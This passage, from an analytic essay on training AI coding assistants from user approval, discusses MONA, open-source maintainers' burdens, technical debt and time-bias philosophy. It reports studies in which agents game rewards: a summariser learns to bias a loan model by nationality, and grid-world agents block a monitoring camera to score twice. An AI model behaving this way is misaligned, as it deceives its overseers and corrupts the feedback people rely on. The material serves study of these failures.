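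The loan experiment also tested this fourth method. A separate model, kept fixed during training, read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision served as approval for the summary. Although the agent still optimised only one step at a time, it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the other model according to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback. They would rather keep approval based on foresight and address one-step problems such as sycophancy by other means, including scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge work they could not assess unaided.

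The result shows that seeing an outcome does not make feedback safe, but the outcome in this case was a bad measure. The artificial data rewarded decisions based on nationality, so an agent that got better results was bound to discriminate. In the shopping experiment, the outcome was hard to fake, and foresight failed. MONA would not remove the chatbot's incentive to mislead customers. Each team tested its method in a setting where the other team's source of feedback was unreliable.

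For each kind of cost, the choice between better-equipped approvers and outcome measures depends on whether the assistant can more easily mislead the approver or corrupt the measure. A count of the hours spent repairing a login page over a month or two seems fairly hard to corrupt. A count of reported breaches is easier to corrupt, since an unnoticed breach looks the same as no breach.

The boundary is also less clear than it looks in the table. A reviewer who has spent ten years repairing duplicated code will predict the future of Patch A better than a novice. That skill comes from seeing outcomes, and MONA can hardly exclude it. But if a developer trained an AI reviewer on how the assistant's own past patches turned out, and repeated this with every new version, outcomes would gradually influence the reward again. Farquhar and colleagues warn against deriving step-by-step rewards automatically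 from results, but they don't say how much indirect influence is acceptable.

### An assistant no more far-sighted than its approver

MONA's drawback is that training adds no foresight beyond the approver's. If the assistant knows that Patch B will save 45 in maintenance but the owner does not, the owner rates A above B, 100 to 80, and MONA trains the assistant to write more patches like A. MONA removes a reason to deceive the owner over several steps, but it gives the owner no new information. Only the explanations, the AI critic or the extra afternoon of study can improve this choice.

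The assistant can still outperform its approver in other ways. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each possible step, an agent that optimises it perfectly will get at least as much reward as the expert. The agent can compare every available step, including some the expert would never have thought of. But it values each step as if the expert would take over afterwards, so it gives no value to a step that helps only as part of a plan beyond the expert's abilities. The researchers say AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve this way.

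To test the effect of worse foresight in the approver, the team used a grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in two. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time behaved as intended. When the team added random errors to the approval, the agent often needed to optimise over more steps to finish the task, but optimising over too many led it to block the camera. With a poor approver, developers therefore have to choose between a less capable agent and a less trustworthy one.

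The errors in that test were random. A real developer would probably train a model to imitate a careful overseer, since nobody can spend hours on every step. That model's errors might follow a pattern that the agent could exploit. Heath (2026) made a first attempt to test this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original team's published data, agents cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. After MONA with perfect approval, they cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward.

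The best version never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The pilot doesn't show whether longer training would have made the agent competent or taught it to fool the two models.

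Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that MONA would be worth the loss of performance only for much more capable systems or where even rare hidden failures were intolerable. Improving the approver doesn't depend on that judgement, because a developer can give the shop owner a security review today, whatever algorithm trains the assistant. The benefit depends on how many of Patch A's faults the review finds.

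## The view that the main costs fall on people who never approve, such as open-source maintainers

The shop owner could learn everything about Patch A from a security review and still want it. Suppose the assistant responds to the review by removing the duplicated code, so that later maintenance costs 15 for either patch. Suppose also that the owner would bear 500 of the 4,000 lost in a breach, and the customers the other 3,500. The other figures are unchanged.

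| | Patch A, repaired | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the owner | 80 | 64.5 |
| Value to everyone, including the owner | 25 | 56 |

The owner's figure for Patch A is 100 − 15 − (0.01 × 500) = 80. It leaves out 20 for the outside maintainers and 35 for the customers' share of the expected breach.

An owner with perfect foresight would choose Patch A. Simulating the next year or adding an AI critic wouldn't change that choice, because the owner already knows what either would reveal. On this view, the main problem with an approval signal is who gives it.

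Economists call a cost like this an externality. An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no say in a decision, which the person deciding neither pays for nor earns from. For example, a factory that saves money by emptying its waste into a river harms the people who fish downstream. Its manager may fully understand the damage and still have no financial reason to stop.

### How easier use can cost maintainers their income

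Open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change, is the main case in this argument because so many programs depend on it and so few users pay for it. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) makes the economic argument most fully. "Vibe coding" here means letting an AI agent choose and assemble software components, often without the user reading their documentation or knowing which ones the agent picked.

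They built a mathematical model of open source, took its numbers from other studies, and used it to derive predictions. They did not test those predictions against what later happened to actual projects.

In the model, AI affects open source in two ways. It makes existing packages easier to use, which helps users and lowers the cost of building new packages on top of old ones. It also reduces direct contact between users and maintainers. Many maintainers earn nothing from downloads but benefit when people visit their website, because some visitors buy a paid extra, hire the maintainer or spread the project's reputation.

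Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, is the clearest example of the second channel. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator reported in early 2026 that traffic to the documentation was down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%. Koren and colleagues also cite an estimate that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, by about 25% within six months. The Tailwind figures come from one company describing its own business, and the drop in Stack Overflow activity may have saved some volunteers work. Still, nobody who accepted AI-written Tailwind code was wrong to do so. The assistant saved them a visit to the website, and each lost visit cost Tailwind's makers almost nothing.

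In the model, a developer first pays to build a package without knowing how good it will be. The developer then decides whether to publish it, which brings a fixed cost for documentation and upkeep, and earns a reward for each user. A user picks a package and then chooses whether to use it directly or through AI. The share who choose AI is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

where ζ is how productive AI use is compared with direct use, and θ is how readily people switch between the two. If both are equally productive, ζ is 1 and half of users choose AI. Two further formulas express the two channels:

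ease of use = (1 − v)^(−1/θ)

reward per user = (1 − v) × the reward before AI

With v = 0.7 and θ = 3, values that Koren and colleagues use, ease of use rises to 1.49 times its old level, while the maintainer's reward per user falls to 0.3 of what it was. The number of published packages falls in the same proportion, so 70% of them disappear. How much this hurts users depends on σ, which measures how readily they can replace one package with another. If σ is 1.5, the loss of variety multiplies users' benefit by 0.3^(1/1.5), or 0.45. Average quality also falls to 0.95 of its old level, because fewer developers start projects and there are fewer good ones to publish. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.64, so users end up 36% worse off even though AI has made every surviving package easier to use.

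The result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that maintainers earn only from direct users. If programmers build with AI but everyone still visits the maintainers' websites, users gain about 5% with the same parameter values. Another is that θ exceeds σ, meaning that people switch between direct and AI use more readily than between packages. If σ exceeded θ, users would gain. The assumed ordering is plausible, but nobody has estimated σ for open source, and the value used for it, 1.5, comes from a study of console video games.

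The model also holds the cost of publishing and upkeep fixed. But maintainers use AI too, and if it cut that cost by 70%, the formulas imply that users would be about as well off as before. The theory therefore explains well how approval by satisfied users could damage something they all rely on, but it doesn't reliably predict how much.

Koren and colleagues calculate that, with 70% of use going through AI, the reward per user could fall by only about 11% before fewer developers started projects. To prevent that, each AI user would have to bring in at least 84% of what a direct user does if maintainers had no other income.

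### Pull requests that are cheap to write

The model leaves out a more direct burden on maintainers, who also have to deal with the AI-written work people send them. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, an outsider proposes a change by opening a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the project or closes it. The maintainer therefore also approves or rejects the code, but usually after the contributor has accepted it from the assistant. That earlier reaction is the one a company such as Cursor collects for training.

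*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examines pull requests that maintainers identified as "AI slop", a common name for low-value material generated quickly and in bulk. The team searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests whose title or label contained "slop" or a similar term, such as "ai spam", and removed false matches by hand. That left 1,786 pull requests, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. Of these, 13 were opened in September 2025 and 335 in July 2026.

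Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%. In an older study from before AI coding tools, the figure for ordinary pull requests was about 85%. The gap is less striking than it looks, because maintainers seldom call a pull request "slop" if they intend to merge it. The size of these pull requests is more surprising. The typical one changed two files in a single commit (one saved set of changes), the same as in the older study.

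The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom had opened only one, so to most contributors the burden on the project was one small request. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests, most of those had fewer than five, and two projects accounted for about 42% of the total. Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound, because many maintainers close poor contributions without calling them slop. They also did not measure how long maintainers spent on each request. Half of the rejected requests were closed within about six hours, but a maintainer could have spent five minutes or a whole afternoon on one in that time.

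Some of the maintainers' stated reasons would be useful to whoever trains the assistant. They closed or flagged 64 pull requests because the fix did not work and 76 because someone had already submitted the same change. But they gave no reason for 439, of which 339 were in the two most affected projects. The researchers suggest fatigue may be the cause, although it could equally be a policy of not replying. Contributors learn very little from a silent rejection, and the assistant's developer may never hear of it.

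A larger study covers AI-assisted pull requests in general, including good ones. Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, examined 22,953 of them by 1,719 people. They scored each person's experience as total commits on GitHub divided by the age of the account, and compared the lower half with the upper half. Pull requests from the less experienced half

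- changed 1.47 times as many files,
- drew 4.52 times as many review comments,
- had a 31% lower acceptance rate, and
- took 5.16 times as long to resolve.

The team read the 15 most heavily discussed feature requests from this group and got some idea of why. In one, the contributor kept submitting small changes to a time limit, apparently because the project's test environment would not run on their own computer. The contributor used the project's shared test system for the testing they could not do privately before asking for review.

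These figures do not show that AI caused the extra work. Beginners needed more help before AI existed, and the study has no comparison group of beginners working without it. The experience score also measures activity on GitHub, so a programmer with twenty years in a bank and a new account would count as a novice. What the study does support is that the person accepting the AI's code is often a poor judge of what a project will need, and that reviewers supply much of the missing judgement. (Companies have the same problem with their own reviewers' time, but they at least pay both people.)

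### What happened to curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices, with an estimated 20 to 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. His blog and weekly emails describe in unusual detail how AI has changed a maintainer's working life. They give only his side, but he has publicly changed his mind several times as the facts changed.

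From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for reporting genuine security vulnerabilities. It paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, considered it a success, but by July 2025 he was less sure. His *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI slop and that only about 5% had identified genuine vulnerabilities. A false report might use confident technical language to describe a memory error that the code did not contain.

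Three or four members of the seven-person security team each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and 30 to 240 hours per genuine vulnerability. Some of Stenberg's colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl. He thought that many of the people responsible sincerely believed they were helping. This fits the externality argument, because someone who asks an assistant to find a security hole and receives a polished report of one has every reason to press thumbs-up.

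By the end of the year AI was also finding real problems. In his weekly email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that six reports had arrived in one week, two of them obvious slop, and that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. On 16 January 2026 he wrote that seven reports had arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability, and sorting them out took "a good while".

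The project ended the bounty at the end of that month and moved its security reports from HackerOne, a website that handles them for many organisations, to GitHub. Reports fell to eight the following month, and one of them described a real vulnerability. At least part of the fall was probably due to the change of website rather than the loss of the reward. The team found GitHub unsuitable and returned to HackerOne, still without offering a reward, and Stenberg wrote in an email of 27 February that new reports arrived immediately.

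By Stenberg's account, the reports became good around March 2026. By late May, Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary*, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports were long, detailed and better than ever before. Halfway through the release cycle, a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on this work, and for the first time his wife raised concerns about his working hours.

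A false report takes up an afternoon of the maintainers' time and yields nothing. A true one can take longer, because someone must also write the fix, work out when the fault first appeared, and explain it to the public. Better assistants therefore still create work for curl's maintainers, but that work is now worthwhile, at least for curl's users, who do none of it and get a safer program.

Most of the vulnerabilities were minor, and AI reports still contained exaggerations. Stenberg (2026) and his colleagues accepted five of the 45 findings from one AI scan as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Following the advice in one of the remaining four would have created the vulnerability it described. In May, somebody with access to Anthropic's Mythos model ran it on curl, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent several hours on them and accepted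 one, which was of low severity. The same report described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

In July 2026 the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg later called this possibly their best decision in a long while, because it freed them to work on features, documentation and code they had neglected. Paying customers kept their support during the break. Stenberg had wondered whether worried companies would sign up for it, but none did.

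The reports resumed in August. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl's next release would move up to 14 October and fix 22 vulnerabilities. One is high-severity, curl's first since 2023. He does not say whether AI found it. Whoever found it greatly helped billions of people, nearly all of whom will never know the fault existed.

### Benefits that approval also leaves out

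That favour is also an externality, and it is the best argument against treating AI-written contributions simply as pollution. A user's approval leaves out benefits to strangers as well as costs, so the external cost e in the formula for a patch's net value can be negative. AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. If developers had trained assistants never to bother maintainers, most of those bugs might still be there. The first task is to distinguish reports that are worth a maintainer's time from those that are not, which the person sending them often cannot do.

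Projects have tried many ways of making that distinction. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) collects the AI rules of 67 open-source projects and communities as of February 2026. Forty accept AI-assisted work under conditions such as disclosure, 14 prohibit it, and 13 apply their ordinary quality rules whether or not a contributor used AI. These counts don't measure how common such rules are, because the team deliberately looked for projects that had them. It found only 37 such projects when it started from the 800 most popular repositories on GitHub.

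A ban on AI-written contributions protects maintainers' time if people obey it, but it has little effect on the approval signal, because the contributor has normally accepted the code before the project refuses it. Some projects also ban AI-written code for reasons unrelated to the burden of review. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, declines it because its copyright status is legally unsettled. A ban also wouldn't bring back the visitors that Tailwind's website has lost.

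Conditions on contributions can improve the signal if they reach the contributor early enough. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires anyone who changes how it works to paste in the results of tests run on their own machine. If the code fails, the contributor will find out before a maintainer does and may ask the assistant for something better. In the login example's terms, the rule moves part of e into the contributor's own costs, where an approver will notice it. It also makes honest contributions more work, particularly for beginners.

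A fee would do the same with money. People suggested to Stenberg that curl charge for each report and refund the fee if the report was genuine. The bounty paid about $1,100 per genuine vulnerability, so someone with a 5% chance of being right could expect about $55 per report, for perhaps a few minutes of prompting. A $60 fee would have cancelled that gain. It would also have given reporters a good reason to rate down an assistant that invents vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought a fee would probably work but found it hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

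Removing the reward was simpler. It takes away one reason to send false reports, but the sender still doesn't have to deal with the consequences of one, so a person who enjoys being helpful can still approve a bad report and submit it.

Maintainers can also filter contributions. GitHub now lets them limit how many pull requests a newcomer may have open or turn pull requests off entirely, and some projects accept newcomers only if an existing contributor vouches for them. AI can do some of the filtering. At curl, AI reviewers comment on proposed changes alongside human reviewers, and Stenberg says the project's merges would be worse without them. A maintainer who uses such a tool becomes one of its approvers, so the tool's developer gets feedback from someone affected by the result. The developer of the contributor's assistant gets no such feedback unless someone passes the verdict back.

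A developer could train the assistant on what maintainers decide. Cursor's reward already discourages suggestions that the programmer will probably reject, but nothing comparable discourages the assistant from helping a user send a doubtful pull request to a stranger. Suppose the developer gave the assistant a reward of 1 for each merged request and subtracted 0.2 for each request it helped submit, merged or not. The assistant would then maximize its reward by encouraging a submission only when the chance of a merge was above 20%. Without the deduction, it would gain from encouraging any submission that had a chance of being merged.

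When rewarding an assistant, a penalty for the maintainer's time matters as much as whether the change is merged. A merge shows that a change was acceptable, but not whether the maintainer spent ten minutes or two days making it so, and an assistant rewarded only for merges could earn more reward by wearing maintainers down. The size of the penalty depends on how much a volunteer's time is worth, which neither the contributor nor the assistant's developer is well placed to judge. Maintainers could set it themselves for each project, much as they already write their own contribution rules.

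To address maintainers' lost income, Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue among the packages their assistants use, much as Spotify pays musicians. This would pay maintainers without changing what users approve of. Paying for every package used might also give a company a reason to train its assistant to write the same code from scratch, which would leave users with more code to maintain. Dividing a fixed share of revenue according to use would avoid most of that incentive. The AI companies would also need to act together, because one that paid alone would have to charge its users more than its competitors do for much the same assistant.

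## The view that a user's discounting of later costs should often be respected

Compensating maintainers would deal with one of Patch A's costs, but the shop owner pays for the later repairs. An owner who knows about them and still wants Patch A has not obviously made a mistake. People who borrow to buy a house also discount later costs, meaning that they count a cost for less because it comes later. On this view, an assistant that insists on the tidier patch puts its developer's priorities ahead of the user's, and a reward that penalises every shortcut would train it to do so.

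### Reasons that have nothing to do with impatience

With the original figures, Patch A brings 20 more than Patch B now and costs 45 more in maintenance. Leave aside breaches and outside maintainers, and let w be how much one unit of later maintenance matters to the owner today:

value of A = 100 − 60w

value of B = 80 − 15w

The owner does better with A if w is below 20/45, or 0.44. Ordinary bookkeeping can produce a weight that low, even though counting a future cost at less than half looks short-sighted. Suppose the repairs fall due in two years and the owner pays 10% a year on a business loan. Each unit then costs 1/1.1², or 0.83, in today's money. Suppose also that the owner has an even chance of closing the shop or replacing the page before then, and that better coding tools will make any remaining repairs a third cheaper.

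| Reasons the owner counts | w | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40 | 65 |
| Interest | 0.83 | 50 | 68 |
| Interest and possible replacement | 0.41 | 75 | 74 |
| Interest, possible replacement and cheaper tools | 0.28 | 83 | 76 |

None of these reasons involves impatience, though the owner could be wrong about any of them. The bet on better tools is probably the weakest, since the same tools may help attackers find security holes.

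A deadline works differently because it changes the present benefit. If Patch B would arrive too late for the Christmas season, its present benefit might be 30 instead of 80. Patch A would then be better, 40 to 15, even without discounting.

A developer can't tell from an accepted patch alone which row of the table describes the owner, or whether the owner knew about the repairs. The economists Rizzo and Whitman similarly argue in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club* that any real measurement of impatience also picks up people's awareness that the world is uncertain, that their tastes may change and that they may die. Choosing the earlier benefit is therefore not enough to show that somebody is biased.

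### What programmers meant by debt

Ward Cunningham (1992), who introduced the debt metaphor, thought that borrowing could be a good idea. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* describes software that his small team built for managers of short-term investments. He compared releasing a first version to going into debt, and wrote that a little debt sped up the work if the team promptly repaid it with a rewrite. The interest was the time that programmers later spent on code that was not quite right. His customers valued a quick response to their requests at least as much as how well the product met their current needs.

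The same report contains an early description of what approval at delivery can miss. Cunningham noted that immature code may work well and be "completely acceptable to the customer", but that too much of it leaves a program nobody can master. He saw the danger in unrepaid debt, which can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

He later thought people had stretched the metaphor too far. In a 2009 video, transcribed as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he said he was never in favor of writing code poorly. He had meant code that reflects the team's best understanding at the time, even if partial, and is clean enough to rework when the team learns more. By this standard, Patch A is a poor use of technical debt, because its five copies of the password check make the later rewrite harder.

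Fowler (2009), in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, uses "debt" more broadly and classifies it by whether it is prudent or reckless and whether the team took it on deliberately. A team takes on prudent, deliberate debt when it weighs the benefit of an earlier release against the work of fixing a shortcut later. If the shortcut is in code that programmers rarely change, they may never need to fix it. Fowler thinks a team that knows how to write clean code but believes it doesn't have time to is usually reckless, because people underestimate how soon good design saves more time than it takes.

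A team that knows nothing about good design can also run up debt inadvertently. Excellent teams do too, because it can take a year of work on a project to discover what the design should have been. Fowler considers their kind of debt inevitable.

AI assistants make it easy to take on technical debt without considering it. The assistant produces a shortcut and the user accepts it within seconds, without either of them weighing an earlier release against the later work. The case for deferring to the user is much weaker here, because the user hasn't decided that the shortcut is worth the later work.

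### A shortcut that is right on average

The case for a shortcut is clearest for prototypes. In *What is technical debt* (2015), 18F, a software team in the US government, calls it a waste to finish an experimental feature that a team may drop. If the team keeps the feature, it can finish the work using what it learned from the experiment. 18F aimed for enough quality to keep up a team's speed rather than a product free of debt.

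Suppose the shop owner wants to find out whether customers would use a wish list. The list holds no personal data, so a fault would harm nobody else. A quick version takes two days to build and a clean one takes six. The owner thinks there is a 70% chance of dropping the feature after a month. If the feature stays, reworking the quick version will take seven days.

expected work, quick version = 2 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.1 days

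expected work, clean version = 6 days

The quick version is the better choice unless the chance of keeping the feature is above 4/7, or about 57%. This holds even though an owner who keeps it will spend nine days instead of six. If an assistant refused to write the quick version, its user would spend almost two extra days on average.

Feedback from later users of the wish list could easily give the opposite impression. If a developer asked only owners whose wish lists were still in use, the quick version would look worse every time, because the owners who had saved four days by dropping the feature would be left out. To judge the shortcut fairly, the developer would also have to count the wish lists that were dropped.

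The calculation also depends on the owner being honest about the 70%, and people grow attached to things that work. If owners actually keep 60% of the things they call prototypes, the quick version takes 6.2 days on average and the clean one is slightly better.

### Whether caring less about later is a mistake

Even when the figures already include interest, risk and similar factors, the owner might still count next year's repairs for less simply because they come next year. Philosophers call this near bias, and most who discuss it have thought it irrational. Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, traces the objection to Plato, who recommended an "art of measurement" against the urge to discount the distant future, and to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that a moment's position in time was no reason to care about it less.

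Derek Parfit made a related argument about public policy in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Governments often discount future harms at a fixed yearly rate and justify the rate by citing uncertainty or the return on invested money. Parfit replied that they should count the uncertainty and the return directly, since neither varies exactly with time. The table of reasons for choosing Patch A counts them directly, and the listed reasons explain the choice without a discount for delay itself.

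In *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, Latham and colleagues distinguish the claim that near bias is arbitrary from the claim that it can leave people worse off. Opponents of near bias often make both claims. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes someone who favors one cookie now because it comes sooner, but sees no point in getting a cookie a day sooner when the wait is already a week. On the strictest view, favoring the cookie now is already a mistake, because distance in time alone is an arbitrary basis for a preference, and acting on it reduces the total pleasure this person can expect, by their own standards.

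Most people also have a future bias, since they would rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them. Philosophers have tended to criticise near bias but not future bias. Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue in *Against Time Bias* that this combination is untenable, and that anyone who rejects near bias should be neutral about time altogether. Their conclusion is conditional, so a reader who finds it absurd to be indifferent between past and future pain could instead be less critical of near bias. Podgorski (2024) surveys the dispute in *Rationality and Time Bias* and finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common-sense position that some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not.

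Rizzo and Whitman are among those who do not accept that near bias is irrational. They suggest that a person's distant future self may have different values, and that discounting that self's happiness is arguably no more irrational than discounting a stranger's. They regard how much to care as an ethical matter. But this defence can also weaken the case for deferring to the user, a consequence Parfit drew too. If the future owner is partly someone else, leaving that owner with the repairs starts to resemble leaving a neighbour with them. Few people change that much over the two years in the login example, though.

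### When the same person chooses differently

Economists are usually less demanding than the philosophers. Rizzo and Whitman explain that economists accept discounting but become suspicious when a person's discount rates are inconsistent.

Present bias produces such inconsistency. Suppose the owner multiplies the value of everything after today by 0.4. On delivery day, Patch A is worth 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 76 and Patch B is worth 80 − 0.4 × 15 = 74, so the owner takes A. A month earlier, the benefits would also have been in the future, so A would have been worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 and B 0.4 × 65 = 26, and the owner would have asked for B. An owner who counts repairs at 0.41 of their cost because of interest and possible replacement would choose A on both dates. Asking users what they want before the work starts could therefore help separate bias from planning.

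Even a reversal may be reasonable. Rizzo and Whitman describe people as negotiating between conflicting desires and learning as they go. The owner may have learned that the careful version takes longer than expected, or that a rival shop opens on Friday. Rizzo and Whitman accept that repeatedly making and breaking the same plan might show a failure to learn, with addiction as a possible example.

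*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge people's welfare without deciding which of two conflicting choices reflects what they really want. It calls x unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In the example of present bias, the owner chooses B in advance and A on the day, so neither patch is unambiguously chosen over the other. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because people only appreciate a reward properly in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone cannot settle this, and they would accept the ambiguity.

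They do allow discarding some choices, such as those made when somebody has confused or manipulated the person choosing. If the assistant had told the owner that Patch A contained no duplicated code, a developer could ignore the owner's approval and still respect the owner's other choices. This approach would leave some pairs of outputs unranked, whereas the standard RLHF comparison always produces a winner.

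Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, take a firmer line. They model a person scrolling through posts or videos as an impulsive "system 1" and a far-sighted "system 2", and treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. After an item that appeals to system 1, the person goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. If it is worth visiting the platform at all, the expected results are

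net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item while system 2 is still interested, and W is the value of doing something else. q is the probability that system 2 stays interested after each item, and p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. In this example, v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| p | Session length | Net benefit |
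|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A well-meaning platform that measured only session length would conclude that raising p from 0 to 0.8 had helped its users, until they suddenly left. But sessions can also get longer because better content raises q, which benefits users. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl because the guests keep emptying it. Refilling it is kind if the bowl contains salad and perhaps unkind if it contains potato chips, though the researchers don't think the best party has no chips.

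A count of accepted code suggestions could mislead a developer in the same way, since users may accept more suggestions because the code is better or because accepting them feels like progress. The model shows how this can happen to a well-intentioned developer. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the far-sighted self is always right, so the model does not establish it.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

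Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, attack that starting point. Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would choose without errors of reasoning, and treat the result as what the person really wants. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser whose decisions are distorted by faulty psychology. They add that nobody has explained how this agent would form its preferences.

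One of their examples is an experiment in which students who had received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who chose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price, if either, is mistaken.

They also imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. If Joe had the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and all the published information on food, he would know exactly how each option would affect his health and enjoyment, but he might still not know how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he can follow the display without making a logical error. A perfectly informed shop owner might likewise pick whichever patch the assistant lists first, and a developer looking for the owner's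 true preference would then find none.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. Energy suppliers sell the same electricity at different prices, and customers who pay more than necessary are presumably making a mistake. Similarly, if two patches do the same job and arrive on the same day, it is a mistake to pick the one that will cost the owner more in repairs. But if one patch arrives sooner and costs more later, neither is better in every respect, so choosing the faster one isn't a mistake of this kind.

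Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that economists can keep the idea of correcting preferences without assuming an inner agent if they rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. That could justify questioning an owner who wants the lowest total cost and agrees that Patch B has it, but asks for Patch A. It would not justify correcting an owner whose priorities are merely unusual.

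People may also want their choices respected even if they know those choices are inconsistent. Infante and colleagues suggest that citizens might want this from public officials, whom they regard as their agents. Users could reasonably want it from an assistant too, although this is a clearer reason to follow their instructions than to train on their thumbs-ups.

### Three conditions for deference

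Much of this disagreement disappears in practice if a developer sets three conditions for respecting a user's discounting. The user should have known about the later cost, because even critics of paternalism accept that people can be mistaken about facts. The user should stand by the choice on reflection and later, which guards against momentary impulses without requiring anyone to weigh the present and future equally. And the user alone should bear the cost, because respecting people's plans for their own money does not mean letting them spend other people's money.

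| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the cost | The assistant explains that each change to the password rules will mean five edits, and the owner accepts | The owner accepts the copied code without noticing it |
| Stands by the choice | The owner has to rework the wish list but would run the same experiment again | A manager postpones the same clean-up every month and regrets it every month |
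| Bears the cost alone | A student writes a rough script for her own thesis and will fix it herself | The owner skips a security fix that mainly protects customers |

Each condition becomes unreasonable if a developer applies it too strictly. Fowler's excellent team could not have known the better design in advance, so a developer can only require users to know what a competent adviser could have told them. For rare losses, that includes how likely the loss is and how large it would be.

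People can also stand by a choice without being pleased with the result. Three in ten owners who build the quick wish list will have to rework it, and they may wish they had known. It is fairer to ask whether they would make the same choice again given what they knew then, although hindsight bias can distort the answer. Someone whose values have changed may also regret a choice that was reasonable when they made it.

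The condition that the user alone bears the cost is the hardest to apply, because almost any program affects other people. An owner who hires a programmer to repair the login page pays for that work, but customers who lose data and volunteers who answer misdirected questions usually get no compensation. A workable version of the condition would allow costs to others that are trivial, or that those people have agreed to or been paid for. The repaired Patch A, which the fully informed owner still wanted, fails even this version because it leaves maintainers and customers with an expected cost of 55.

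An unmet condition does not always justify overruling the user. If the owner didn't know about the duplicated code, the assistant can explain it and ask again. If the owner keeps regretting the same shortcut, the assistant can offer a reminder or follow a rule that the owner set in advance. The main objection remains despite the owner's consent only when the cost falls on others.

Even a legitimate preference can be bad training data for other users. Suppose 60 of 100 users want a quick prototype and 40 want something permanent, but none of them says so in the request. If they each choose the patch that suits them, a reward model learns to score quick patches about 0.4 points higher, and the assistant learns to give quick patches to everyone. If users stated their purpose in the request, the reward model could learn when each kind of patch is appropriate. Respecting users' discounting therefore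 depends on finding out why they accept a later cost, and pressing Tab to accept a patch does not record the reason.

The four views differ on several factual questions. If people who accept later costs mostly know about them and bear them themselves, developers have good reason to defer. If those people are uninformed, biased or passing the costs to others, each problem needs a different remedy. The value of better-equipped approval depends on how much a reviewer can see in the time available and whether AI critics find what reviewers miss. Waiting for consequences is worthwhile only if the later costs of approved code have proved large. It helps with rare, severe defects only if the feedback can reveal more about them than many good approvals do. It also matters whether training on approval increases hidden costs or merely fails to reduce them, and whether managers who had to meet quarterly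 targets sacrificed long-term value.

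## Are approvers biased, uninformed, or not the ones who pay?

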